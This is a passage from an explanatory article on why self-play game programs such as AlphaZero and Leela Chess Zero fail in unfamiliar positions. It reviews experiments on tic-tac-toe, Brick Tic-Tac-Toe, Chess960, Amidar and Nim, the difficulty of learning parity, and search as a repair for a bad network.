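The coefficient is 25 in the first case and 2 in the second. If training stops when G is 0.01, the policy could fall short by up to 2 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.5 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total here is 2. The number of steps the theorem allows grows with the square of the coefficient, so the first case may need about 156 times as many.

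The coefficient is finite only when the training starts include every state that the optimal policy visits (*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2022), so it is infinite if every episode starts in A. An infinite coefficient doesn't prove that learning will fail. A learner that starts in A may well reach B, C and D through its own moves, and a tighter version of the bound accounts for this by using the states visited during training instead of the starting states. In the Nim example, though, even the tighter version is infinite for a test at N = 99, because once the learner always opens correctly from N = 100, it never sees that board again.

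Agarwal and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient methods cannot avoid this dependence, even with exact gradients. Their example is a corridor with a reward only at the far end. A policy that chose the right one of two actions half the time would get through a 20-step corridor about once in a million attempts, so the gradient would be tiny.

The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, is an exception. With exact gradients and a table that has a separate entry for every state, it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the optimum. For γ = ½ and ε = 0.01, that is 800 steps, whatever the mismatch. But when a function with fewer parameters replaces the table, the bound again includes the mismatch coefficient, multiplied by the error that remains in the function's best fit. This term disappears if the learner's features can represent the values exactly. The learner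 still needs training data that cover the different directions in which its features can vary, but there may be far fewer of these than there are states. This favours priors, because good built-in features can reduce the variety of training a learner needs.

One remedy that needs no such features is *exploring starts*, which means beginning training episodes from many different states. If all states are equally likely as starts, the coefficient can't exceed the number of states. That limit is useful for a small game but not for chess, which has too many states. Starts that resemble good play would give a much smaller coefficient, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that constructing them deliberately requires knowledge of the optimal policy.

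### Does exploration noise solve the problem?

In a finite training run, AlphaZero can miss positions that its exploration could in principle reach. The noise in its search lets it try any legal move during training, so every position that legal play can reach should come up eventually, even if all games start from the same place. With unlimited training, that might be enough for a program that stored a separate entry for each position. But suppose a position arises only after four particular moves, each of which the program plays 1% of the time. It will then occur in one game in 100 million. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had 4.9 million games, so the chance of meeting this position even once would have been about 5%. The odds get worse as the program improves, because it plays bad moves less often.

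A finite network adds a second difficulty, because all positions share the same weights and the training loss counts each position as often as it occurs. Suppose the network evaluates a won position as a certain defeat. The squared error is (1 − (−1))² = 4, the largest possible. If the position makes up one in a million training examples, this mistake adds 0.000004 to the average loss, the same amount as an error of 0.002 in every position. Gradient descent will therefore tend to fit the frequent positions first, since correcting even a total misjudgement of a rare one barely reduces the average loss.

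### Checking every position in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to test this directly. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports training AlphaZero on it for 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move. The game has 5,478 legal positions, so this was about 90 games per position. The program also chose its first few moves in each game at random, in proportion to their visit counts.

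The researchers first played the trained program against a perfect opponent, in 1,000 games for each of five random seeds and with each side moving first. It quickly reached the optimal result in tic-tac-toe, a draw. They then compared the value network's estimate with the true value in every legal position. Many estimates were badly wrong, and in roughly 4% of positions the squared error exceeded 3, which means the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one.

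The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited, so half a million games with random exploration had not covered even this tiny game adequately. Grupen and colleagues report an average error of 1.44 for generalisation. A network that scored every position as a draw would never have an error above 1, so the trained network seems to have been worse than no evaluation in unfamiliar positions.

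Grupen and colleagues also trained a version that began each game from a random legal position, in effect using exploring starts. It made almost none of the large errors. Since this version had no additional knowledge of the game, the result supports the view that narrow training caused the large errors, at least in tic-tac-toe. They warn that the method does not scale to more complex games.

Built-in knowledge helped too. Their own method adds rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of positions to the training data and lets the value network choose some of the moves. It cut the generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64 and the share of large errors to 0.6%. The symmetries are a prior, but choosing some moves by value also changes which positions the program visits, so the gain can't be attributed to the prior alone.

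The program can choose the right move even when its value network is wrong. In some positions, the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Search also hides many errors, because the game is short enough that search often reaches the end and finds the true result. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, likewise concludes that search hides failures in the policy and value networks. The complete program may therefore be much closer to optimal across all positions than its value network is. But the matches were an easy test, because a perfect opponent never makes the mistakes that would lead to unusual positions.

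Grupen and colleagues found the same kind of error in two larger games, 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, by making the program play the move it rated lowest. In 100,000 games of self-play for each, they found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. They kept only positions with large errors, so these counts show that such positions are easy to find but don't measure how common they are.

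### Games in which a champion may have to be an expert

Zhou and Riis conjecture that in some games a player cannot become a champion without also becoming an expert. They mean games where the winning side can't restrict the opponent enough to keep play within familiar positions. They call the idea intuitively plausible but do not prove it.

Taken literally, the conjecture fails for most games of interest, because any expert can be changed to play a bad move in one position that it could reach only through its own earlier mistake. The changed program is still a champion but no longer an expert. The more interesting version concerns what a program can learn. In some games, perhaps any rule simple enough for training to find and good enough to win from the start also gives the right move in every other position.

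Nim with many heaps of different sizes is a natural candidate. The opponent can lead the winning side into a very wide range of positions, and a player who can't remember the previous position has no obvious way to handle them all without the nim-sum. The networks that Zhou and Riis trained on such boards had trouble learning the rule at all. If a game does have this property, a program that learned to win from its usual start would also play competently from other positions, and the second premise would be false for that game.

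## Experiments that change the starting position

In the tic-tac-toe study, AlphaZero's value network made its worst errors in positions that rarely or never came up in training, but search hid many of these errors. Other researchers have started trained programs from unusual positions and counted the wins. The results range from clear victories to total failure, partly because some of these starting positions differ much more from the training games than others.

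### How far a start can be from training

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts the states of a game by whether and how an agent can reach them. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent meets when it plays from the usual start. *Off-policy* states are those a different way of playing would reach from the same start. *Unreachable* states make sense in the game, but no sequence of actions from that start leads to them. Witty and colleagues point out that much published work tests agents only in on-policy states, which is the weakest test of generalisation.

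In chess, an opening that AlphaZero never chooses is off-policy. The usual starting position with the white king and queen swapped is unreachable, because neither piece can move until a pawn does, and pawns never move back.

Changing the board has a more lasting effect than rearranging the chess pieces, because an odd arrangement matters less as the pieces move, while a blocked square stays blocked for the whole game. Changing the board's size is a bigger change still. AlphaZero's network cannot take a board of a different size as input, although some researchers have designed networks that transfer across sizes.

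More exploration from the usual start can bring rare positions into training, but not positions that are unreachable from that start. The agent must either generalise to those or train from other starts. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that exploration may help even with unreachable positions. Suppose an agent trains only along its best route, where the background happens to be one colour whenever the right action is to go down. The agent may learn to choose its action by the colour. If it also trains on positions off that route, where going down is right against other backgrounds, it is more likely to ignore colour, including colours it has never seen. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, with a small constructed example.

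### AlphaZero from human and tournament openings

AlphaZero's matches from set openings used only positions that can arise in ordinary play. The popular human openings were the 12 recorded more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and they had already come up in AlphaZero's training. Silver and colleagues ran a 100-game match against Stockfish from each opening, and AlphaZero won all 12 matches.

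The 2018 paper adds a match from the opening positions of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won this match convincingly too. Silver and colleagues note that both programs rated many of the positions as unbalanced, which makes the match better evidence of breadth. Two equally strong players rarely reach a one-sided position early in the game, so self-play had probably produced fewer of these.

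AlphaZero's overall result in the TCEC openings, across both colours, is a fairer measure than its results with the black pieces, in which the news site chess24 saw "feet of clay". A player who starts at a disadvantage will lose more games even with perfect knowledge of the position, and Stockfish also lost more games than usual in this match.

These matches don't show how much strength AlphaZero lost, if any, since it could have played below its best and still beaten Stockfish. Generous time limits also helped, because a large search can correct many of the network's mistakes. In the 2017 paper's 100-game matches, AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough to examine about 4.8 million positions at 80,000 a second. In the 2018 matches, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, or about 600,000 in ten seconds.

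### A board with one blocked square

The experiment in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* changes the board. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 7 × 7 grid with rows A to G and columns 1 to 7, and the first to get four in a row wins. One square, the brick, is closed to both players. If the board fills up before either player gets four in a row, the second player wins, so there are no draws.

The first player can always force a win. Three pieces in a row with both ends empty are enough, because the opponent can block only one end. The first player builds two lines at once, and the opponent can stop only one. The paper gives a winning sequence that starts at C3 and works with the brick at D4 (the centre) or E5. Rotating the board extends the argument to every other brick position. So if the first player loses, they must have made a mistake.

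The researchers trained a small version of AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick always at D4, using 100 simulations per move. They then had it play first in 100 games against a minimax program, which looks two moves ahead and assumes best play by both sides. With the brick at D4, AlphaZero won 100–0, even when it used its policy network without any search. With the brick at E5, it lost 0–100, and it still won none when the search was raised to 1,000 simulations.

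The researchers trained two more agents, one with two possible positions for the brick and the other with three. They tested all three agents with the brick in each of the 49 squares, for ten games per square.

| Brick positions in training | Result at E5, 100 simulations | Wins over all 49 squares, 100 simulations | Wins over all 49 squares, 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 0–100 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
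| D3, D4 | 100–0 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3, D4 | 100–0 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search raised the first agent's win rate from 28.4% to 74.3% without any further learning. Training on three positions helped even more, giving a win rate of 90.4% with only 100 simulations per move. Those take about 6 seconds, whereas 1,000 take about 55. With both wider training and more search, AlphaZero lost 7 of 490 games.

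The network started from random weights each time, and nobody told it how to play around a brick. The improvement therefore supports the view that narrow training caused most of the failure.

### How much the brick experiment can show

The first agent could not learn what a brick does. Its network received three grids as input, marking its own pieces, the opponent's pieces and the brick. The brick was always at D4 in training, so the third grid never changed. The rules "nobody can play on the brick" and "nobody can play in the centre" fit every training game equally well, and, as in the no-free-lunch argument, the agent could not tell from the data which was right. In the test, the brick was at E5, so players could use D4, where the network had never seen a piece.

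A defender of priors can reasonably reply that priors are meant to settle such questions. A person who hears the rules knows at once that the brick works the same way anywhere. The search also had the correct rules, but the network's estimates guided it.

The agent trained only at D4 lost every game at E5, which also makes it look worse than it was overall. With 1,000 simulations, it won 364 of its 490 games across the board.

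The 100–0 win of the agent with three training positions doesn't show that it can handle unseen starts, because it had already trained with a brick at E5. To get more data, the researchers added mirror images of every training position, and flipping the board both left to right and top to bottom moves a brick from C3 to E5. The agent with two training positions did pass a test on an unseen start, since flipping D3 gives only D5, and D4 stays where it is.

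The mirror images also slightly affect the results over all 49 squares. With left–right and top–bottom flips included, the three agents had trained on 1, 3 and 7 squares. Even if they won every game on those squares, their win rates on the others would still be about 27%, 60% and 89% with 100 simulations. The gain from wider training therefore extends well beyond the squares the agents trained on.

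AlphaZero's opponent, a minimax program, had handcrafted knowledge of the game. It scores every possible line of four squares from a table, which gives 0.0003 for two of the first player's pieces in the middle of an otherwise empty line and 0.015 for three pieces and a gap. A line that contains the brick scores zero, so the programmers had in effect built in what a brick does. The minimax program won all 490 games when it played first. This shows that built-in knowledge can generalise fully in a game simple enough for people to write that knowledge down. It doesn't show what the same knowledge would do for AlphaZero, since the two programs differ in almost everything else.

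Tree search without a network is a more informative comparison, because it starts with only the rules. With the brick at E5, it won 51 of 100 games as first player against minimax, using 10,000 simulations, each played out with random moves. AlphaZero won none there with 1,000 simulations, so a network with misleading estimates may be worse than no network at all. But the paper gives exactly the same scores for plain tree search on both boards, including 51–49, 9–91 and 15–85. Separate matches that involve random play would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures may be unreliable.

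The evidence is also weaker than the number of games suggests. Without search, AlphaZero always plays its network's most probable move, and minimax has no obvious source of randomness except ties, so those 100 games may have been one game repeated 100 times. In the tests over all 49 squares, some games from the same square must have had different results, because ten identical games per square would make every total a multiple of ten, and none of AlphaZero's six totals is a multiple of ten. Even so, there were only 49 different starts.

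The training run was also much smaller than AlphaZero's for chess. The program collected 6,000 positions in each of 850 rounds, or 5.1 million including mirror images. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion. A larger run might have produced a better player, but with the brick always at D4, it would still have given the program no information about bricks on other squares.

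### Fischer random chess as a control

If narrow training causes brittleness, programs trained on a narrow set of expert examples should be brittle too. Fischer random chess, or Chess960, can test this. It keeps the pieces and aim of ordinary chess but shuffles White's back row, and Black's mirrors it. The king must start between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours, which allows 960 arrangements. Ordinary play can reach hardly any of them.

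In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to rate every legal move. The trained networks choose the move with the highest predicted rating and do no search.

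The smallest network reached 2054 Elo in ordinary chess on Lichess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, mostly against other programs. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the true loss of strength is uncertain, but if the ratings shared a single scale, a player 515 points behind would score about 5%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the new starting positions were too different for the network to handle. They did not report this test for their larger networks.

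Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested knowledge of the rules separately from playing strength. They trained a transformer with about 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Unlike AlphaZero, the network had no filter to remove illegal moves, yet 99.36% of its moves in Fischer random chess were legal, compared with 99.92% in ordinary chess. Its knowledge of how the pieces move therefore did not depend on the usual starting position.

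Its strategy transferred less well. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess, rated 88 points above the tournament average, but fifth in Fischer random chess, 110 points below average. A full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Fischer random games, so the network's trouble extended beyond the opening.

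On Lichess, however, the same network was rated almost equally in ordinary chess (1550) and Fischer random chess (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents also played worse in Fischer random chess, because people rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for the best move in either game. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2021) similarly writes in *Chess960 Superhumans!* that the gap between people and chess programs feels even larger in Fischer random chess than in ordinary chess. If so, people also play worse from an unfamiliar start, despite a lifetime of experience.

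Both transformers learned from positions in human games and from Stockfish's evaluations, so neither learned from scratch. Brittleness can therefore occur without self-play, and expert examples don't prevent it if they come from games that began in the usual starting position. A better-chosen prior might still help, because these networks had very little chess knowledge built in.

### Leela Chess Zero in Fischer random chess

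Leela Chess Zero is a closer match to AlphaZero, since it learns by self-play and uses tree search, but the evidence on how it plays Fischer random chess is informal. According to the release notes for one version (Lc0, 2019), the program supported the variant's castling rules but did not yet have code for training on it. Testers could therefore see how well a network trained for ordinary chess played the variant.

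In a 2020 forum thread, *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, one tester reported that a standard Leela network had done "amazingly well" in a related program, but guessed that training for chess960 would add 100 to 150 Elo points. The tester expected any benefit to come early in the game, because later positions look much like those of ordinary chess. The developers had already trained a small network for the variant, but it was an early test run, so its weak play is little evidence about the value of such training.

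Nay Lin Tun (2020), in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, reported that Leela was the only program that had not yet lost a game in a Fischer random tournament. Its network had probably had little or no training for the variant. In the same thread, another member quoted a Leela developer who called the network "clueless" about the details of castling in the variant.

Other members of the forum were less impressed. One estimated the shortfall of older Leela networks at more than 50 Elo points. Another noted that two of Leela's rivals also used networks without training for the variant, and that Leela had only drawn its six games against a program called Ethereal. Leela was about 200 Elo points stronger than Ethereal in ordinary chess, so its expected score was about 4.6 out of 6, but it scored 3. Six games are too few to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with a moderate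 loss of strength.

If these estimates are roughly right, Leela lost about 50 to 150 points, far less than the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues tested. Search is a likely reason, since it works from the actual position and can correct the network's initial assessment, as it often did in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*. But the two programs also differ in training and network design, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

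### An arcade game with one line filled in

Witty and colleagues tested agents that learned to play Amidar from scratch, without self-play or search. In Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, the player moves along a grid and earns reward for each line segment it crosses for the first time. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player.

The agents were *deep Q-networks*, which estimate the future reward of each action from the pixels on the screen. Every training game began in the same position and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so an agent could score well by learning one good route.

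Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game that let them change the starting state. In one test, they filled in one of the 88 line segments. This left the agent no further from completing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth. In other tests they filled up to four segments, added a new one, moved the player, removed enemies or shifted one enemy along its path. The agent did worst with filled segments and new player positions. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed any segment.

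Scores could drop partly because the altered games are harder or offer less reward. To check, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of change. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with random player positions, so the same kind of learner could cope with these changes if it trained on them. But even an agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14% of the normal reward.

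The researchers also placed agents in off-policy states by letting a person, another agent or random actions play the first part of the game. The agents did better in these states than in unreachable ones, where games were shorter and the network's estimates of future reward were less accurate. In normal play, the estimates were too high about as often as they were too low, but in both kinds of unfamiliar state they were consistently too high, so they did not reflect the trouble the agent was in.

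Training for longer in the same setting slightly reduced generalisation. The best remedy, beginning every training game with 50 random actions, nearly doubled the agent's reward in the altered games and in states that human players had reached. Random actions lead only to reachable states, yet they also improved play in unreachable ones, as *Explore-Go* would predict. However, the agent's reward had been very low, so it was still low after this improvement.

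Witty and colleagues point to a fuller solution in 2017 work by Kansky and colleagues, in which a reinforcement learner with a suitable representation of the game extrapolated well under similar conditions. This supports the case for built-in structure, at least for agents that would otherwise have to identify a game's objects from pixels. AlphaZero's input already gives the position of every piece, so such help would probably add less in a board game.

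## When the network cannot learn the underlying rule

In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, an AlphaZero agent that failed on a changed board played well after more varied training. Such training may not help in Nim, because the winning rule, though it can be stated in one sentence, is hard for a neural network to learn from examples.

### A rule with no partial credit

The rule is to leave the opponent a nim-sum of zero after every move. With the heap sizes in binary, this means that every column contains an even number of 1s. Zhou and Riis start their smallest game from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

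| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 8s and 1s columns are odd, so the nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the 8s column, so the winning move must reduce that heap, and removing all of it makes every column even.

The answer would be different if the heap of 7 held two fewer counters. The board would then be 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, with a nim-sum of 11, and the only winning move would be to take seven counters from the heap of 9.

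Each column is a parity problem, and parity depends on every digit. Suppose we cover the largest heap, which can hold anything from 0 to 9 counters, and look at the other four. Their nim-sum lies between 0 and 7, and the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap has exactly that size. Whatever the visible heaps are, exactly one of the ten possible sizes is losing, so if all sizes are equally likely, we can't tell anything about who is winning from the visible heaps. Zhou and Riis contrast this with chess and Go, where a player who sees only half the board can usually still get some idea of who is ahead.

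Each small step of gradient descent has to reduce the error a little. But a network that tracked 19 of 20 random digits would predict their parity no better than one that tracked none, so partial progress does not reduce the error. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that, for any fixed parity above a minimal size, a network with one hidden layer trained by a version of gradient descent fails to learn anything meaningful.

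A network can represent the rule even when it has trouble learning it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) compiles the nim-sum directly into a network's weights, without training. The network plays Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters and never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes another kind of network that can represent parity and has no bad local minima of the usual sort. Even so, the path to lower loss from a half-learned state can start out almost flat, and it gets flatter as the number of digits grows.

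Self-play makes the rule even harder to learn because some of the labels are wrong. A winning position is labelled a loss if the player later blunders and loses. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that, with a modest share of wrong labels, networks do no better than guessing at parity on inputs of moderate length.

### Rising ratings and poor evaluations

In a March 2026 paper in *Machine Learning*, Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards of five, six and seven heaps. Their network was an LSTM, which reads its input piece by piece and keeps a memory of what it has read. It received a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each one removed and a −1 between heaps.

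Each new version of an agent played all its predecessors, and the results were converted into Elo ratings. The five-heap Nim agent's rating rose quickly and the six-heap agent's more slowly. The seven-heap agent also improved, but levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. These ratings show only that the agents became better than their earlier versions. Testing them against a perfect Nim player, which is easy to program, would have been more informative.

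Zhou and Riis also compared the networks' value estimates with the nim-sum rule, counting an estimate as correct if it was positive in a winning position and negative in a losing one. They checked every position on the five-heap board and 10,000 random positions on each of the others. The last column of the table, calculated from the rule, gives the score for answering "winning" every time, if all positions count equally.

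| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Always answering "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The five-heap network's 90% is less impressive than it looks, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing. A network that had learned just that most positions are winning could score the same. The 50% that Zhou and Riis treat as the level of chance is right only for a sample in which half the positions are losing. The seven-heap network may have scored so low because about half of its self-play labels were wins, since the winner's and loser's positions alternate within a game. A network that finds no pattern in such labels will give values near zero with more or less arbitrary signs.

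The policy network also got worse as the board grew. It clearly beat random choice on five heaps, but on seven its top-ranked move was hardly more likely to be a winning one than a random move. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis says that self-play agents can become competitive while missing the best move in many positions.

The decline from five heaps to seven is due partly to parity and partly to much thinner training coverage of the larger boards. If each of roughly 500 rounds used 100 new games of typical length, training produced about 130 examples per possible position on five heaps but only slightly more than one on seven.

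### When search can repair a bad network

From the five-heap start, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%, and the value network correctly rated the result as very good. With two fewer counters, in heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight from the last heap, which loses. The search did not correct this. It tried the winning move once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

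The value network correctly rated the favourite move as lost, at −0.99, which should have directed the search to other moves. But the policy network gave the winning move a probability of less than 0.2%, and the first visit to that move must also have returned a low value, because a high one would have attracted many more visits under AlphaZero's selection rule. Both outputs were therefore wrong about the winning move, and the search hardly examined the positions that followed it.

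The four million simulations failed because the network directed nearly all of them to other moves, not because computing power was lacking. Legal play from this board can reach only 2,880 positions, and a program working backwards from the empty board could evaluate them all almost instantly.

Narrow training may have contributed. The position can arise only if the first player opens with a losing move, and the trained agent almost always opened correctly, so it had probably seen few such positions since the early rounds, when it played poorly and many of its labels were wrong.

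Search did correct an error on the six-heap board, in a position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The four moves the policy network ranked highest all lost, but it gave the top one a probability of only 47.4%. The value network also overrated one of the losing moves, and after 1,024 simulations the winning move had received only three visits. Its share of visits rose to 53.7% by 65,536 simulations and 99.1% by 4.2 million. Zhou and Riis attribute the recovery to the policy network's lower confidence, which let the search explore other moves more.

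At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly and the value network rated every move near zero, so the search had almost no guidance. Zhou and Riis report that it failed to find any of the three winning moves. However, one of the moves they list, taking seven counters from the heap of 9, loses. The nim-sum is 15, so the winning move in that heap is to take three, and they give no figures for that move. The other two moves they list do win, but each received only about 1% of the search's visits, less than an equal share among 49 moves.

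Leela Chess Zero makes milder errors of this kind. Zhou and Riis tested it on a chess position that works like a small Nim game, in which players may take only one or two counters at a time from heaps of 3 and 2. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. Its value network correctly gave the winning move a 90.3% chance of winning, and the search switched to that move after a few simulations. In another position, from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after a million simulations, which is a serious failure, but nothing in the example links it to parity.

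Chess endgames provide a larger test of when search helps. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with tables of perfect play for three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In 20.7 million positions, a strong network made 47,586 mistakes without search and 714 with a search of 400 simulations per move.

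In one example from Haque and colleagues, the policy network gave a slightly higher probability to a drawing queen move than to a winning one, but the value network rated the winning move much higher (0.35 against 0.01), and the search chose it after only a few simulations. In another, both networks favoured a drawing king move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. They conclude that search corrects a bad policy when the value estimates are accurate. When the estimates are inaccurate, a small search can even replace the policy's correct first choice with a mistake.

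### Two controls

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out why their agents struggled. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position, and kept the rest of the five-heap training the same. After each search, the program moved the stored numbers part of the way towards the new results.

The tables reached about 80% accuracy. The policy table scored roughly twice as high as the policy network, but the value table did no better than the value network. The training loop can therefore produce good move choices on this board, and much of the policy network's weakness must come from the network itself.

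This result complicates the case for priors because it shows that an inductive bias can be worse than none if it does not fit the game. A lookup table, which has no bias about unseen positions, chose better moves than a network that had one, so the network's problem on such a small board was that it tended to extrapolate in the wrong way.

A table cannot generalise. If training never visits a position, its entry keeps the initial settings, with equal probabilities for all moves and a value of zero. This matters little when there are 3,840 positions and training can visit most of them. A fifty-heap board built on the same pattern has about 3 × 10⁷⁹ positions, so a learner needs some bias that connects the positions it has seen with the rest.

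The other control used the same network on a different game, a *partisan* version of Nim. One player may take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. A player with no counters left to take loses. Both players should therefore take one counter at a time to make their supply last. If they do, the player with more counters wins, or whoever moves second if they have the same number. The network learned this within ten rounds.

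The quick success shows that the network could read the board and that the training code worked. It is weaker evidence that parity made ordinary Nim hard to learn, because the change also simplified the choice of move. In partisan Nim, "take one" is always a best move, whereas in ordinary Nim the right number depends on all the heaps. A better control would be a game without parity in which the best move varied as much as in ordinary Nim.

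### A limit on shallow networks

Riis uses circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to compute a function. The result concerns a simplified network whose units switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. The number of layers and the range of allowed weights and thresholds stay fixed as the board grows.

If such a unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 3, it switches on when at least three of its inputs are on. It gives the same answer for 3 active inputs as for 50, so it is poorly suited to telling odd from even. Riis proves that networks of these units belong to a class of circuits called AC⁰. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that circuits of this kind cannot compute parity for inputs of every length unless their size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

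The same limit applies to Nim, because on boards with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1, finding the winning move requires computing the parity of the number of heaps of 1. So no network of this restricted kind can always find that move from the current position alone on boards of every size.

The theorem does not cover the agents that Zhou and Riis trained. Ordinary networks have positive and negative weights with a wide range of values, and an LSTM takes more steps to read a longer board. Riis shows that reading the heaps one by one avoids the barrier, because the network can keep a running nim-sum and update it with each heap. The LSTM's design allowed a similar method, but the network did not learn it in training. Its failure therefore looks like a problem of learning, which the theorem does not address.

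### Three ways around the limit

Reading the board heap by heap is one of three ways around the limit that Riis describes. Another is to show the network both the previous and current positions. The network can then cancel the opponent's last change, as in restoration mastery, by comparing two versions of a single heap instead of combining all the heaps.

Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using supervised learning instead of self-play. A perfect player generated a million examples, each consisting of a position with nim-sum zero, the position after a random move, and all the correct replies. One network received only the position after the move, and the other received both positions.

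On positions held back from training, the first network chose a correct move only about 8% of the time. Always guessing the same nim-sum would succeed about 7% of the time if all 15 non-zero values were equally common. The second network reached 54% after 23 passes through the data, 88% after 45 and over 99.99% by the end of training. After 23 passes it made 46,206 mistakes, and in all but two of them, only the lowest binary digit of the change it made to a heap was wrong.

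The first network's failure suggests that narrow training is not always to blame. It trained on a wide range of positions with perfect labels, and the test positions came from the same source. It still learned almost nothing useful, while adding information about the previous move solved the problem. Variety alone was not enough here, but this was a single run with a small network, and a larger one might do better.

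The remaining method uses several simple policies to play the game out. Suppose both sides take one counter at a time from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. There are 25 counters, so the first player makes the last move, which shows that the lowest digit of the nim-sum is 1. Other policies take two, four or eight counters whenever possible, and combining their results reveals the other digits. Riis trained a network to imitate four such policies and used it to correctly classify all 2,000 positions as winning or losing, although two of the policies were right only about 74% of the time when tested separately.

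### Do these methods count as priors?

All three methods build in structure, in the broad sense that a designer chooses the input, the form of the network or the search procedure, but they differ greatly in how much knowledge of Nim they contain. The policies that take two, four or eight counters come directly from the binary rule, so someone who did not know the solution would be unlikely to choose them. Reading the board in sequence is much more general and would suit many tasks.

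Showing the network the previous position is also a general choice that a designer could make without knowing the nim-sum. AlphaZero's chess network already received the last eight positions, whereas Zhou and Riis gave theirs only the current one because past moves don't affect the best move in Nim. But the network in the successful experiment had much more help. It received the heap sizes in binary, and a player who knew the rule supplied every label and ensured that each example began from a nim-sum of zero. A self-play learner would have to discover that such positions are worth reaching, and Riis did not test whether it could.

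The Nim results offer some support for the claim that the right prior can supply what training lacks, but they do not show that the prior must be knowledge of the game. They also do not show how much generic changes to the network or the search would help. Zhou and Riis used a small LSTM with 128 hidden units and ran their searches on eight processors. They found that adding layers made training less stable, but did not try other kinds of network. An LSTM is sensitive to the order of the heaps, which is irrelevant in Nim. A network that ignores order by design might need fewer examples, though it would still have to learn parity. Zhou and Riis also did not test newer versions of AlphaZero's search, and they do not claim to have proved that self-play cannot master the game.

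It is also unclear how many other games share the difficulty. Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position. Every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, by a classical theorem, and Zhou and Riis infer that the problem extends to impartial games in general. Riis is more cautious, noting that not every impartial game requires a player to combine many independent parts, which is where parity becomes hard. Chess and Go are not impartial games, and Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, states that the findings do not diminish what self-play has achieved in them.

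## Unfamiliar opponents and unfamiliar partners

Even when the board and rules are the same as in training, a program can face a player unlike any it has met. Self-play makes this likely, because the other player is always a copy of the learner. How much this should matter depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect player does no worse against unfamiliar opponents than against a copy of itself, so losing to a weak opponent is a sign of imperfect learning. In cooperative games, and in many games with more than two players, a program can find a perfect solution in self-play and still do badly with unfamiliar players.

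### Matching pennies and the coordination game

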